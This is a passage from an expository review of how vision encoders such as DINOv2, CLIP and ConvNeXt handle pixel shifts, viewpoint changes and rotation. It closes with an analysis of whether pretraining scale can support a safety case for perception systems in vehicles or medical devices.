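AFC, the convolutional predecessor of this network, keeps much of its advantage when shifts are realistic rather than cyclic. It never changes its output under a cyclic shift. In Shifman and Weiss's test, the worst realistic one-pixel shift changes its closest image for 10.2% of pictures, which they present as a failure, but the rate for the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, from which AFC derives, is 40.8%. The label changes for 2.7% of pictures with AFC and 10.2% with ConvNeXt-T. AFC is also much steadier than DINOv2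 and OpenCLIP by every measure at one pixel. Its design seems to be the reason, since it used no web data and they trained on a hundred or a thousand times more pictures.

How much accuracy it loses is less clear. Shifman and Weiss measured 74.9% on their 1,000 pictures but elsewhere cite a published figure of 82.1% on the full validation set. Chance alone can't account for a gap of 7 points. AFC's relative advantage over DINOv2 in label stability also shrinks as shifts grow. At nine pixels, the worst shift changes AFC's label for 12.3% of pictures and DINOv2's for 15.8%.

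### Letting the picture choose its own crop

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that works with any encoder and needs no retraining. Their method scores every k × k crop of the n × n image and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the encoder. If the image shifts by one pixel, the same crop is usually still in it, one pixel over, and still scores highest. The encoder then receives the same pixels and produces the same output.

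The score must depend only on the pixels inside the crop, but it doesn't have to indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers and takes the remainder after division, which makes the score practically random. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions brighter or darker than their surroundings. Both accept only a crop that scores higher than its eight neighbours.

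The guarantee follows from counting crops. Along each side of the picture, a crop can start at m = n − k + 1 positions. Now consider the picture together with all versions of it shifted by up to Δ pixels. Between them, they contain crops at m + 2Δ positions along each side of the scene. Only the m − 2Δ positions in the middle lie inside every version. If the highest-scoring crop of the whole collection is one of these, every version contains it and every version selects it. Assuming that the maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere, this happens with probability

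((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The fraction is squared because the crop has to lie in the middle both horizontally and vertically. For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, there are 85 positions along each side, which gives (83/87)², or 91.0%. So for at least 91% of pictures, on average, no one-pixel shift can change the output, whichever encoder is used.

Smaller crops give a stronger guarantee but show the encoder less of the picture. A 140-pixel crop covers only 39% of the picture's area. The next table shows the practical effect of this loss, using the random score. The changes in the table are for the worst one-pixel shift.

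| Encoder | Accuracy, before and after | Label changes, before and after | Closest image changes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1%, 82.7% | 6.6%, 1.3% | 37.6%, 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3%, 67.8% | 14.6%, 2.1% | 43.0%, 4.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5%, 78.1% | 5.7%, 1.7% | 34.4%, 5.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3%, 73.3% | 10.2%, 2.3% | 40.8%, 6.5% |

The measured results are better than the guarantee because two different crops of a picture often get the same label. For DINOv2, accuracy falls by about 1.5 points and label changes fall by four fifths. Shifman and Weiss put the method's loss of accuracy at roughly 1%, which is about right for the two web-scale models but not for the ConvNeXt networks, which lose around 5 points. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP apparently work better than the ConvNeXt networks when given only part of a picture, though the study doesn't show whether this advantage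 comes from the data, the training method or the design.

Crop selection guarantees that at least 91.0% of pictures keep their label, but DINOv2 without it already kept the label for 93.4% in the test. The guarantee is more useful for the closest-image search, where DINOv2 alone scores only 62.4%, or for someone who needs a figure that doesn't depend on measuring a particular encoder. If a developer instead selects 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel picture, which should not reduce accuracy, the formula guarantees only (31/35)², or 78%.

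The guaranteed share also falls quickly with distance, to 75.4% at Δ = 3 and 42.3% at Δ = 9. In the nine-pixel test, crop selection with the random score raised ConvNeXt-L's worst-case label stability only from 85.7% to 86.2% and lowered its accuracy by more than 5 points.

The proof requires whole-pixel shifts, because a crop must reappear with exactly the same pixel values. Real cameras move by fractions of a pixel, which blends neighbouring values and slightly changes every crop. Shifman and Weiss suggest enlarging the picture before choosing the crop, but leave this for later work. Sensor noise causes the same problem, because it makes two photographs of a still scene differ. The random score seems especially vulnerable, because taking a remainder can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large one in the score. The Mexican hat score varies smoothly and might be less affected, but it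 fits the assumption of a randomly placed maximum less well.

Allowing crops to wrap around the edges guarantees the same prediction under any whole-pixel cyclic shift, because every shifted version contains the same set of crops and the program always picks the same one. With the Mexican hat score, DINOv2 keeps 83.9% accuracy on all 50,000 validation pictures and never changes its answer under these shifts.

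### Position in DINOv2 and DINOv3

Later studies help separate the effect of position encodings from that of the patch grid. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to each part of a picture. They trained a linear probe on DINOv2's patch embeddings, then cyclically shifted the test pictures and moved the resulting embeddings back to their original places before applying the probe. They scored the predictions by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averaging over classes. Shifting the pictures lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.760, while turning them upside down or by 90 degrees lowered it to less than 0.48.

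This result seems to favor DINOv2, but it doesn't contradict Shifman and Weiss, because the roll was probably by a whole number of patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues also tested a version of DINOv2 without any position encoding, and its score stayed at 0.757. That is what we would expect from a whole-patch roll, which should move this version's outputs exactly with the picture. Such a roll keeps the contents of every patch the same, so the test would have measured the effect of new position codes and a seam, but not the effect of a grid that cuts objects in different places.

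The study mainly aimed to remove traces of position from the embeddings. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced DINOv2's position codes with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches more the farther apart they are. They measured distance as if opposite edges of the picture touched, so no patch is nearer to an edge than any other. After fine-tuning, this version scored 0.769 both with and without the roll.

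To see how much positional information the original embeddings contain, they trained a linear model to predict each patch's coordinates from its embedding. They used microscope pictures of materials, which look much the same everywhere and so offer few real clues to position. The linear model's R², the share of the variation in the coordinates it explained, was 0.86 for a small DINOv2 and 0.97 for a small DINOv3, but only 0.12 for CLIP. On pure noise, the values were 0.89, 0.98 and about zero, respectively.

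DINOv3's high value is surprising, because Meta gave it a relative position scheme, rotary encoding, partly to keep position out of the embeddings. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer on a fixed random input and found that it could learn to output coordinates with rotary encoding but not with ALiBi. In DINOv3, the position signal grows stronger from layer to layer, probably because each layer applies the encoding again. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating electron microscopes, reports the same growth in an average over 45 micrographs. *INSID3* (2026) finds a related fault when matching objects between two photographs, which is that DINOv3 gives similar embeddings to places with the same coordinates, whatever they show. It subtracts the part of the embedding that encodes position, but only for matching between pictures, since position helps with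 grouping parts within one picture.

Such traces cause errors mainly when there are few labels. With many training pictures, a probe learns to rely less on position, which predicts class poorly. Pawlowsky and colleagues segmented micrographs of a nickel alloy using only 15 scribbled labels spread over five training pictures. Their segmentation scored 0.29 with DINOv2 and 0.57 with the ALiBi version. With more labels, the best scores were 0.69 and 0.75, respectively.

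These results don't reliably predict how an encoder responds to one-pixel shifts. A single pixel is one sixteenth of the width of a DINOv3 patch, so a smooth trace of position would barely change. An encoder with few position traces can also be unstable. CLIP has hardly any in Pawlowsky and colleagues' test, yet OpenCLIP's closest image changed more often than DINOv2's when Shifman and Weiss moved the picture. The patch grid seems the more likely cause of those changes. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 also cut pictures into fixed patches, but their training differs enough that we can't simply assume they would change as often as OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

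### Panoramas and models that answer questions

Cyclic shifts are realistic for only one common kind of picture, the 360-degree panorama, because its left and right edges meet in the real scene. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rotated 2,386 panoramas in steps of 45 degrees, or one eighth of their width, and measured how much the similarity between picture and caption changed in three OpenCLIP models. They set the limit at the point beyond which a change would be an outlier among the changes caused by mirroring the same panoramas.

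All three models stayed within the limit for the smallest rotation in either direction and failed for all five larger ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't robustly understand that a rotated panorama shows the same scene. We can learn little about small shifts from this result, since the smallest was 128 pixels and the models passed it. Cropping may also explain the failures. OpenCLIP's standard preprocessing trims a wide picture to its central square, which for these panoramas is half the width. If the researchers kept that step, a half-turn would have replaced the model's entire input with a different part of the scene.

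They also fine-tuned the image encoders to give a panorama the same score before and after a random rotation. All three models then passed at every rotation, but their scores for unrotated panoramas matched the original model's slightly less closely.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, report that multimodal language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, often change their answers when an image moves by a few pixels or a question is harmlessly rephrased. Newer models have since replaced these two. Hosted models can also answer the same question about an unchanged image differently on different runs, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the shift.

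*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) covers a broader set of alterations, including geometric changes, rotations and added text. On SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, at least one alteration changed the model's decision for about 37.6% of pictures, and added text alone did so for 23.9%. The 37.6% figure resembles Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, but it can't serve as an estimate for small shifts because it counts a picture if any of several quite different alterations changed the decision.

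## Turned objects and moved cameras

When a camera turns very slightly, nearly everything in the picture shifts by about the same amount. When the camera moves to one side, or the object turns, some surfaces come into view and others disappear. Developers can move a photograph's pixels to make any number of shifted copies, but not a new viewpoint.

### What a photograph leaves out

Suppose a camera with focal length f sees a point at distance Z in front of it and X to the side. The point appears in the picture at x = fX/Z. If the camera moves sideways by t, the point appears at

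x′ = f(X − t)/Z,

so it has moved across the picture by −ft/Z. This movement depends on Z, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. A cup one metre away moves ten times as far as a wall ten metres away, and the movement uncovers a strip of wall that was hidden in the first picture. Turning a picture in its own plane is much simpler, because each pixel's new position depends only on its old one.

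To train a network on new viewpoints, a developer needs several photographs of each object, a 3D model of it, or a program that predicts the parts a photograph doesn't show. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) considered it impractical to photograph enough objects in unusual poses to match training sets of 300 million images. They also thought there were too few high-quality 3D models to generate such a set.

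Web photographs show objects from many sides, but few people photograph a chair from below. DINOv2's training doesn't directly make up for these rare views, because it compares crops of the same photograph, which share a viewpoint.

### Small movements found by search

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early test of small viewpoint changes. Madan and colleagues wanted to know whether networks fail even on viewpoints within their training range. Nobody can define that range exactly for web photographs, so they rendered about half a million images of 3D models in 11 classes, drawing the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges. Every object had the same plain material, and every image had the same background.

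Their search starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. It then repeats these steps up to 15 times:

1. Draw a set of slightly different camera settings from a normal distribution centred on the current best guess.
2. Render a picture for each setting and classify it.
3. Stop if the network gets any of them wrong.
4. Otherwise, use the settings that brought the network closest to an error to update the centre and shape of the distribution.

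The search stays within the training range, so an unfamiliar viewpoint can't explain the failures it finds. It can also vary the lighting instead of the camera.

| Network | Accuracy on random test pictures | Camera search finds an error | Lighting search finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
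| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |

For ResNet-18, the camera settings changed by an average of 1.83% of their range, and the lighting settings by 6.52%. The paper's first version, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021), gave limits of 3.6% for the camera and 11.6% for the lighting.

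These changes are a small share of the range, but some can shift the viewing angle substantially. Camera coordinates could run from −8 to 8, so 1.83% is about 0.3 units if it is a share of that range. A sideways move of 0.3 units changes the viewing angle by about 4 degrees when the camera is 4 units from the object, and by about 30 degrees at the minimum distance of half a unit.

The networks were also quite inaccurate to begin with. Madan and colleagues found that the networks' ordinary errors were spread across the whole range of camera settings, so a network would often get one picture right and a nearby one wrong. In the table, the more accurate networks are generally harder to break, just as more accurate networks generally changed their labels less often under one-pixel shifts. The two networks designed to cope with pixel shifts still failed about half the time.

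Madan and colleagues favour the explanation that, when inputs have many dimensions, most examples may lie close to the true boundary between classes, so a slight error in the learned boundary leaves many of them near inputs the network misclassifies. They tested this on artificial points from two easily separated classes. Networks became robust once the training set was large enough, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many points. With 500 dimensions, 10 million points weren't enough. At some training set sizes, some networks were robust while others trained on the same points from a different random start were not. Photographs differ a lot from these points, so the numbers don't apply to web-scale training, but the experiment shows how robustness could improve with more data and still require a very large amount of it.

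The paper's evidence on CLIP is much weaker. Madan and colleagues used a network to predict how scenes in ordinary ImageNet photographs would look from slightly different positions. Their search found new views that CLIP misclassified, but they show only examples and give no failure rate, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are. They discarded blurry views, but the network may have introduced subtler faults, and nobody can check whether the views fall within the range of CLIP's training data.

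### Views that move the embedding

Three years later, in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested nine vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They measured how much each model's embeddings changed between neighbouring views. One of their datasets, ABO, has 8,200 household objects rendered every 5 degrees around a full circle. The other, CO3D, has videos people took while walking around real objects.

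For a view v with a set N of neighbouring views, the instability score is

ins(v) = (1/|N|) Σ<sub>u∈N</sub> d(f(v), f(u)),

where f is the encoder and d is cosine distance, or 1 minus cosine similarity. A view counts as unstable if its score is in the top 3% for that model and dataset. Every model therefore has the same share of unstable views by definition, and one can't rank the models by counting them.

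A deployed system usually has only one view of an object and no neighbouring views to compare it with. So Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict from a single embedding whether a view was unstable, and tested it on objects it had not seen. Its accuracy was 82 to 97% on ABO and 72 to 77% on CO3D, depending on the model. Always answering "stable" would be right for 97% of all views, so these figures are informative only if the test set had a more even mix of stable and unstable views.

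They then divided the unstable views into two clusters. One mostly contained "accidental" views, which hide an object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on. The other mostly contained views that are probably rare in training data, such as a mattress seen from the front. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on each kind of view.

| Model | ABO, stable | ABO, rare | ABO, accidental | CO3D, stable | CO3D, rare | CO3D, accidental |
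|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| DeiT III | 91.4% | 73.0% | 63.8% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |

The model with the largest loss varies with the kind of view. On rare views in ABO, DINOv2 loses 18.9 points, the most of the nine models. On CO3D's rare views, it loses 14.9 points, while CLIP loses 3.6 and SigLIP less than 1. DeiT III, trained only on ImageNet, does badly on both datasets. Michalkiewicz and colleagues single out CLIP as less stable than ConvNeXt, particularly for accidental views. However, that ConvNeXt is far larger than the CLIP model tested, and its 846.5 million parameters suggest that it is the ConvNeXt-XXL pretrained on 2 billion web pairs, not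 an ordinary ImageNet network.

The comparison between models is rough because each model has its own list of unstable views. The lists matched moderately well for accidental views but hardly at all for rare ones. On average, only 12% of the rare views on either of two models' lists were on both.

The accuracy losses also reflect how hard accidental views are to classify, not the effect of the 5-degree movement used to identify them. An edge-on painting, for example, is hard for anyone to recognize. Zero-shot CLIP labelled only 0.8% of ABO's accidental views correctly, compared with 40.2% of stable ones. The linear probe labelled 63.2% of the accidental views correctly, possibly because it had learned that a thin vertical strip in this dataset is usually a painting.

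Systems built on these encoders had similar trouble. LLaVA, which uses CLIP's encoder, described a dresser as a book and a mattress as a computer. A program that uses DINOv2 to reconstruct an object's 3D shape from one picture produced flattened or distorted shapes when the picture showed an unstable view.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well encoders, including newer ones, segment objects across viewpoints. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2, DINO and then generally CLIP, with SigLIP 2 substantially worse. This nearly reverses the order on CO3D's rare views, so neither family of encoders is steadier for every use. The orders probably differ because the tasks do. Classification only requires the embedding of the whole picture to stay on the right side of a boundary, while segmentation requires the embedding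 of each part to remain recognisable.

### Large turns

Most other work on viewpoint uses large turns, so its results shouldn't be read as evidence about small ones. In 2022, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on ObjectPose, a set of rendered pictures of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a park bench. They turned each object through a full circle in 2-degree steps and counted every pose more than 10 degrees from upright as unusual.

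Accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on average for objects in unusual poses than for nearly upright ones. The best network, Google's Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5 points and the worst lost 45.5. Turns of 90 degrees caused the most errors.

Networks trained on more images generally did better, and Noisy Student had trained on 300 million. But SWAG, a family of models trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat it, and a smaller Noisy Student network did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images. Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared images, while SWAG's used only crops and flips. CLIP also lost a lot of accuracy, despite training on 400 million image-text pairs. Unlike the other two, it wasn't fine-tuned on ImageNet, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

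Results were better on real objects. On ten kinds of object from CO3D, the 38 networks scored 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs from ImageNetV2. Two CLIP models, a Noisy Student network and a SWAG network scored nearly the same on both. People who walk around an object with a phone rarely film it from below or upside down, so this test is milder but closer to ordinary use. These results are probably the best sign in this study that web-scale pretraining helps with viewpoint.

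In a follow-up, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also tested people and multimodal models. They showed 51 objects without a background, both upright and turned at random, and asked which of two names was right, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG, 3.6 billion images | 100% | 70.1% |
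| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

SWAG scored 70.1%, which is what a model would score if it recognised about 40% of the turned objects and guessed the rest. The test is somewhat unfair to networks, since Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the turned pictures because Noisy Student had misclassified them. Five vision networks averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the other turned pictures.

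Gemini, a 2024 model, nearly matched people on this test. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may reinterpret the picture using the two names, as people can, or that its training data may have differed. They couldn't tell which, so we can't credit its success to scale. All the multimodal models in the table are now old.

For turns of up to 10 degrees, the five vision networks in the same study scored between 91% and 100%. These scores are consistent with Madan and colleagues' results, because average accuracy over small turns can be high even when a search could find a harmful turn near many of the pictures. They suggest that a small turn chosen at random rarely causes serious problems for large pretrained networks, at least with an isolated object and only two names to choose from.

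### Objects in another place or at another size

Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-SCORE*, studied changes that don't reveal new surfaces of an object. They cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds without prominent objects, varying each object's location, size or rotation. These changes are also large, since an object could be anywhere from the centre to the edge of the picture and fill between 1% and 100% of its area.

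Dividing a model's accuracy at each location by its accuracy at its best location allows models of different accuracy to be compared. By this measure, a CLIP model was slightly steadier than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 was more than 10 points more accurate on ImageNet. The advantage was mainly near the edges, where the subject of an ImageNet photograph seldom appears. Because the measure is relative, it doesn't show that CLIP labelled more of the displaced objects correctly.

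The results for size were mixed. CLIP may have been slightly steadier for small objects, and the ResNet-50 for medium-sized ones.

Yung and colleagues also looked for traces of the patch grid in vision transformers by moving objects in steps of about 4 pixels, and found none. Shifman and Weiss, however, saw the predicted probability of a class rise and fall as a picture moved across the grid. Both results can be right, because Yung and colleagues averaged over more than a thousand combinations of object and background, and gains for some pictures would cancel losses for others.

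### Rotation in the picture plane

CLIP was also steadier than the ResNet-50 when Yung and colleagues rotated the pasted objects. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder did better than the one with a vision transformer, so the transformer design doesn't explain CLIP's advantage.

Rotation in the plane is easy to add to training. Noisy Student's training included rotating the whole picture, and the model was very robust when Abbas and Deny tested it in the same way. It was less robust when they rotated only the object against an upright background, or turned the object to show another side.

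DINOv2 segments heavily rotated images poorly in the test by Pawlowsky and colleagues, but its positional encodings don't seem to be the cause. On images rotated by 90 degrees, the original model scored 0.456, a version without positional encodings 0.436, and the ALiBi version 0.445, all far below their scores on upright images. The rotation also turns the contents of every patch, and the encoder and its probe had presumably learned mostly from upright scenes.

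Multimodal models have trouble telling how far a picture has been turned. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models to name the rotation. Nearly all models recognised upright pictures, and several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised more than 70% of upside-down ones. No model tested, including GPT-5, could reliably tell 90 from 270 degrees. People averaged over 97% accuracy on a subset of 50 photographs.

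GPT-4o correctly identified the rotation of 69% of the pictures turned by 90 degrees but only 19% of those turned by 270, an average of 44%. Choosing at random between 90 and 270 for every sideways picture would average 50%, so GPT-4o's higher score at 90 degrees seems to reflect a bias toward that answer.

This is a weakness in describing the picture's orientation, and it is little evidence of whether the models still recognise what is in the picture. An encoder that gave exactly the same embedding for all four rotations would be ideal for naming objects but would fail RotBench completely. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on rotated pictures. It became much better at recognising upside-down ones, but whenever it improved at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa.

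## Whether scale can be credited in a safety argument

Most experiments on web-scale encoders compare models with one another. A developer who wants to put one of these models into a car or a medical scanner must instead convince a reviewer that the whole product is acceptably safe. The size of the pretraining set is tempting evidence because the supplier has usually published it and it is easy to cite.

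### How an assurance argument works

In safety-critical industries, engineers set out their reasons for believing that a system is safe enough in an assurance argument, which together with its evidence forms a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition, under which a safety case must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of the safety case that covers a machine-learning component.

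One of their examples is a car that has to notice pedestrians. The requirement on the component is that, 50 metres from a crossing, it identifies the people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Nobody can test a neural network against a phrase like "correct positions", so engineers translate it into something measurable. For instance, each box that the network draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. They add robustness requirements, such as finding people in any pose and in all the lighting the car will meet. Simplified, part of the argument looks like this:

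| Part of the argument | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| Reasoning | The measurable requirements together capture what the car needs from the component |
| Narrower claim | The network finds people in any pose |
| Evidence | Results on independent test pictures of people in many poses |

A reviewer can challenge the argument at any level. For example, the test pictures might contain no one in a wheelchair, or the requirements might leave out rain.

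Hawkins and colleagues also include arguments about the data and the learning process in this structure, but only as reasons for extra confidence in the main argument. Test results or mathematical proofs show that the network meets each requirement. They also write that one can't claim that the data alone guarantee that the network will meet the requirements. Good data only make it possible to train a suitable network.

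### The argument from scale

The safety argument is that the encoder was trained on billions of images, so small changes to its input will not alter its output in use. This relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that a network trained on such varied images must have learned to ignore small changes.

A brief search found no published safety case that rests on the scale of pretraining. Many safety cases are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that nobody relies on scale. The closest argument comes from researchers who, according to Shifman and Weiss, assume that a large and varied dataset "will cause the classifier to learn to be robust". They proposed this as a direction for research, not as proof that a product was safe.

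In CLIP's model card on Hugging Face, OpenAI puts every deployed use of the model out of scope, commercial or not. It advises against even image search in a confined setting unless someone has thoroughly tested the model on that task with a fixed list of classes. OpenAI cites a "high need for task specific testing".

Published safety cases for vision components rest on evidence other than scale. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking. It follows the AMLAS method, which produces 34 documents and other items of evidence. These include safety requirements, separate test data and a log of the model's likely errors, but none of the 34 is simply a count of training images.

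The debate about pretrained components in vehicles has begun with language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) distinguishes "upstream" assurance, at the model's supplier, from "downstream" assurance, in the vehicle, and examines the duties each side has to the other. It builds an argument about one hazard, delayed steering, and finds that the solutions in current automotive standards are incomplete for language models. The paper does not cover image encoders, but a carmaker that buys one faces the same division of duties.

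### Five steps from billions of images to a safe system

Written out in full, the argument from scale needs all of the following to be true:

1. Training on more images makes an encoder more robust.
2. An encoder that copes with pictures from new sources also copes with noise, blur and small shifts.
3. If average accuracy holds up under these changes, individual answers stay the same.
4. Web images cover the conditions that the product will meet.
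5. A robust encoder makes the complete system robust.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim despite the evidence offered for it. There is at least one defeater for each of these steps.

More images tend to raise accuracy, and more accurate models tend to change their labels less often. But Fang and colleagues traced almost all of CLIP's robustness gains to which images were in its training set. A ConvNeXt-L trained on 1.3 million images also changed its labels under one-pixel shifts about as often as DINOv2 did. So the number of images is at best a rough proxy for whatever makes an encoder robust.

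A model's robustness to images from new sources is weak evidence of its robustness to corruptions. Taori and colleagues found only a weak relation between effective robustness to new photographs and effective robustness to artificial corruptions. A supplier's results on sketches and artworks are therefore little help in predicting how its model will handle blur.

High average accuracy doesn't imply stable answers. On Koddenbrock and colleagues' street scenes, corruption hardly changed CLIP's average accuracy, yet CLIP's labels changed slightly more often than those of two models whose accuracy fell a lot.

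Whether web images cover the conditions of use depends on the product. They probably include a great deal of ordinary JPEG compression and mild blur, but they cannot be relied on to cover rare distortions. A transformer pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs recognised few of Li and colleagues' most heavily distorted Vertical Lines pictures until it had trained on that distortion. Viewpoint is another likely gap, since a camera in a car's bumper records the road from a height at which few people take photographs.

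The last step fails because the encoder is only one part of the system. The constants used to rescale pixel values affected how well CLIP models handled noise, and fine-tuning for a task removed much of CLIP's effective robustness. A system can also be safer than its encoder, for example if it combines several frames or checks a camera against radar.

Doubts about the individual steps compound. If a reviewer gave each of the five steps a 90% chance of being true, and the steps were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

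The claim's wording is also a problem, because "small changes will not alter its output" covers every picture and every small change. A single counterexample refutes it. Shifman and Weiss found counterexamples for 6.6% of their pictures with DINOv2, using only one-pixel shifts and the class label as the output. According to Liu and colleagues, one property of a sensible robustness measure is that widening the range of allowed changes never makes a model look more robust. A developer who writes "small" without giving a range has therefore left out part of the claim. For a reviewer to check the claim, it would have to name the changes, their strengths, the output that matters and the highest acceptable failure rate.

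### What 1,000 trials can show

Suppose a developer tests the finished system 1,000 times under small changes and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.0030, or about 0.3%.

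If a model completes a large number of trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A developer who needs to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. With 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3% if there are no failures and about 0.47% if there is one.

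The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials are video frames from ten drives, 100 from each, and the frames in each drive all succeed or all fail together because conditions barely change. Then there are effectively only ten trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 26%. Testing 1,000 shifted copies of the same few photographs has the same weakness. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so the trials must come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

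Even a good bound limits only the rate of failure under randomly chosen changes, which is a weaker property than worst-shift robustness.

Now compare this with a measured result. DINOv2's label consistency under a random one-pixel shift was 97.6%. Per 1,000 pairs of a picture and its shifted copy, that is

1,000 × (1 − 0.976) = 24 changed labels.

This rate is eight times the 0.3% that 1,000 tests without a failure would have supported. A developer who promised stable labels because of DINOv2's pretraining would have been wrong for one pair in 42.

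The 24 changed labels could lead to fewer than 24 cases of harm. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to harm, such as a car continuing at speed towards a pedestrian. A changed label leads to such a state only if several other things also happen. A one-pixel shift should leave average accuracy about the same, so roughly as many labels go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and at most about 12 of the 24 changes can be new errors. Many of those errors will not matter, since ImageNet has separate labels for terrier breeds that a car would treat identically. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph affects safety less than misreading it as 70 mph.

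The system may also tolerate the error. In another of their examples, a detector that can't reach its 80% accuracy requirement on every frame feeds a system that takes the majority result from several frames. If the detector were right 80% of the time on each of five frames, and its errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. However, errors in neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent. Shifman and Weiss found that label changes clustered in a minority of pictures, which suggests that a difficult scene could cause errors in several frames in a row.

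A changed embedding is even less direct evidence of a hazard. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rotating a picture lowers the similarity between its old and new embeddings for every encoder tested. DINOv2's similarity falls most steeply, while SigLIP's and Qwen2.5-VL's stay relatively high. An encoder that represents an object's orientation has to change its embedding when the object turns, and a robot that grasps cups would need that information. The change causes an error only if it moves the embedding across a boundary that the later task uses. The differences between models may also reflect how their embeddings were extracted, since the Qwen figure averages over all the vision tokens, while DINOv2's comes from a single summary vector.

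Stable output can be dangerous too. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame is perfectly consistent on that scene, and voting over frames would not correct the mistake.

### The case for giving scale some credit

Scale is still relevant. DINOv3, a very large web-scale model, has the best published ImageNet-C score in the DINOv3 comparison. CLIP and DINOv2 lost less accuracy than a strong ImageNet-trained network as snow and cartoon styles gradually grew stronger. EVA, which learned from a web-scale CLIP model, performed well under brightness checkerboards that were unlikely to be common in its training data. If someone had to choose between two untested encoders and knew only that one had web-scale pretraining, that one would be the sensible choice.

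Scale can justify choosing a candidate and expecting it to test well. This helps in practice because thorough testing is too expensive for any team to do on dozens of encoders. But where corruption scores exist, they are a better guide than size. For example, EVA-CLIP is far larger than DINOv2 but has a higher corruption error. Design also matters, since Liu and colleagues found that CLIP's vision transformers were consistently steadier than its ResNets of similar size.

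Scale could also reduce the amount of testing, because prior knowledge can replace some of the trials in a Bayesian analysis. If web-scale pretraining were worth 1,000 additional trials without failure, then 1,000 real trials without failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.15% instead of 0.3%. But that number is hard to justify without a record of how often each of many encoders with similar pretraining failed in similar uses. The experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 provide nothing like this, and their results vary so much between models and types of change that I would set the number at or near zero for now. A supplier with years of field data might eventually be able to defend a higher number, but most of the evidence would then come from the field data rather than from scale.

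### Evidence that can carry the claim

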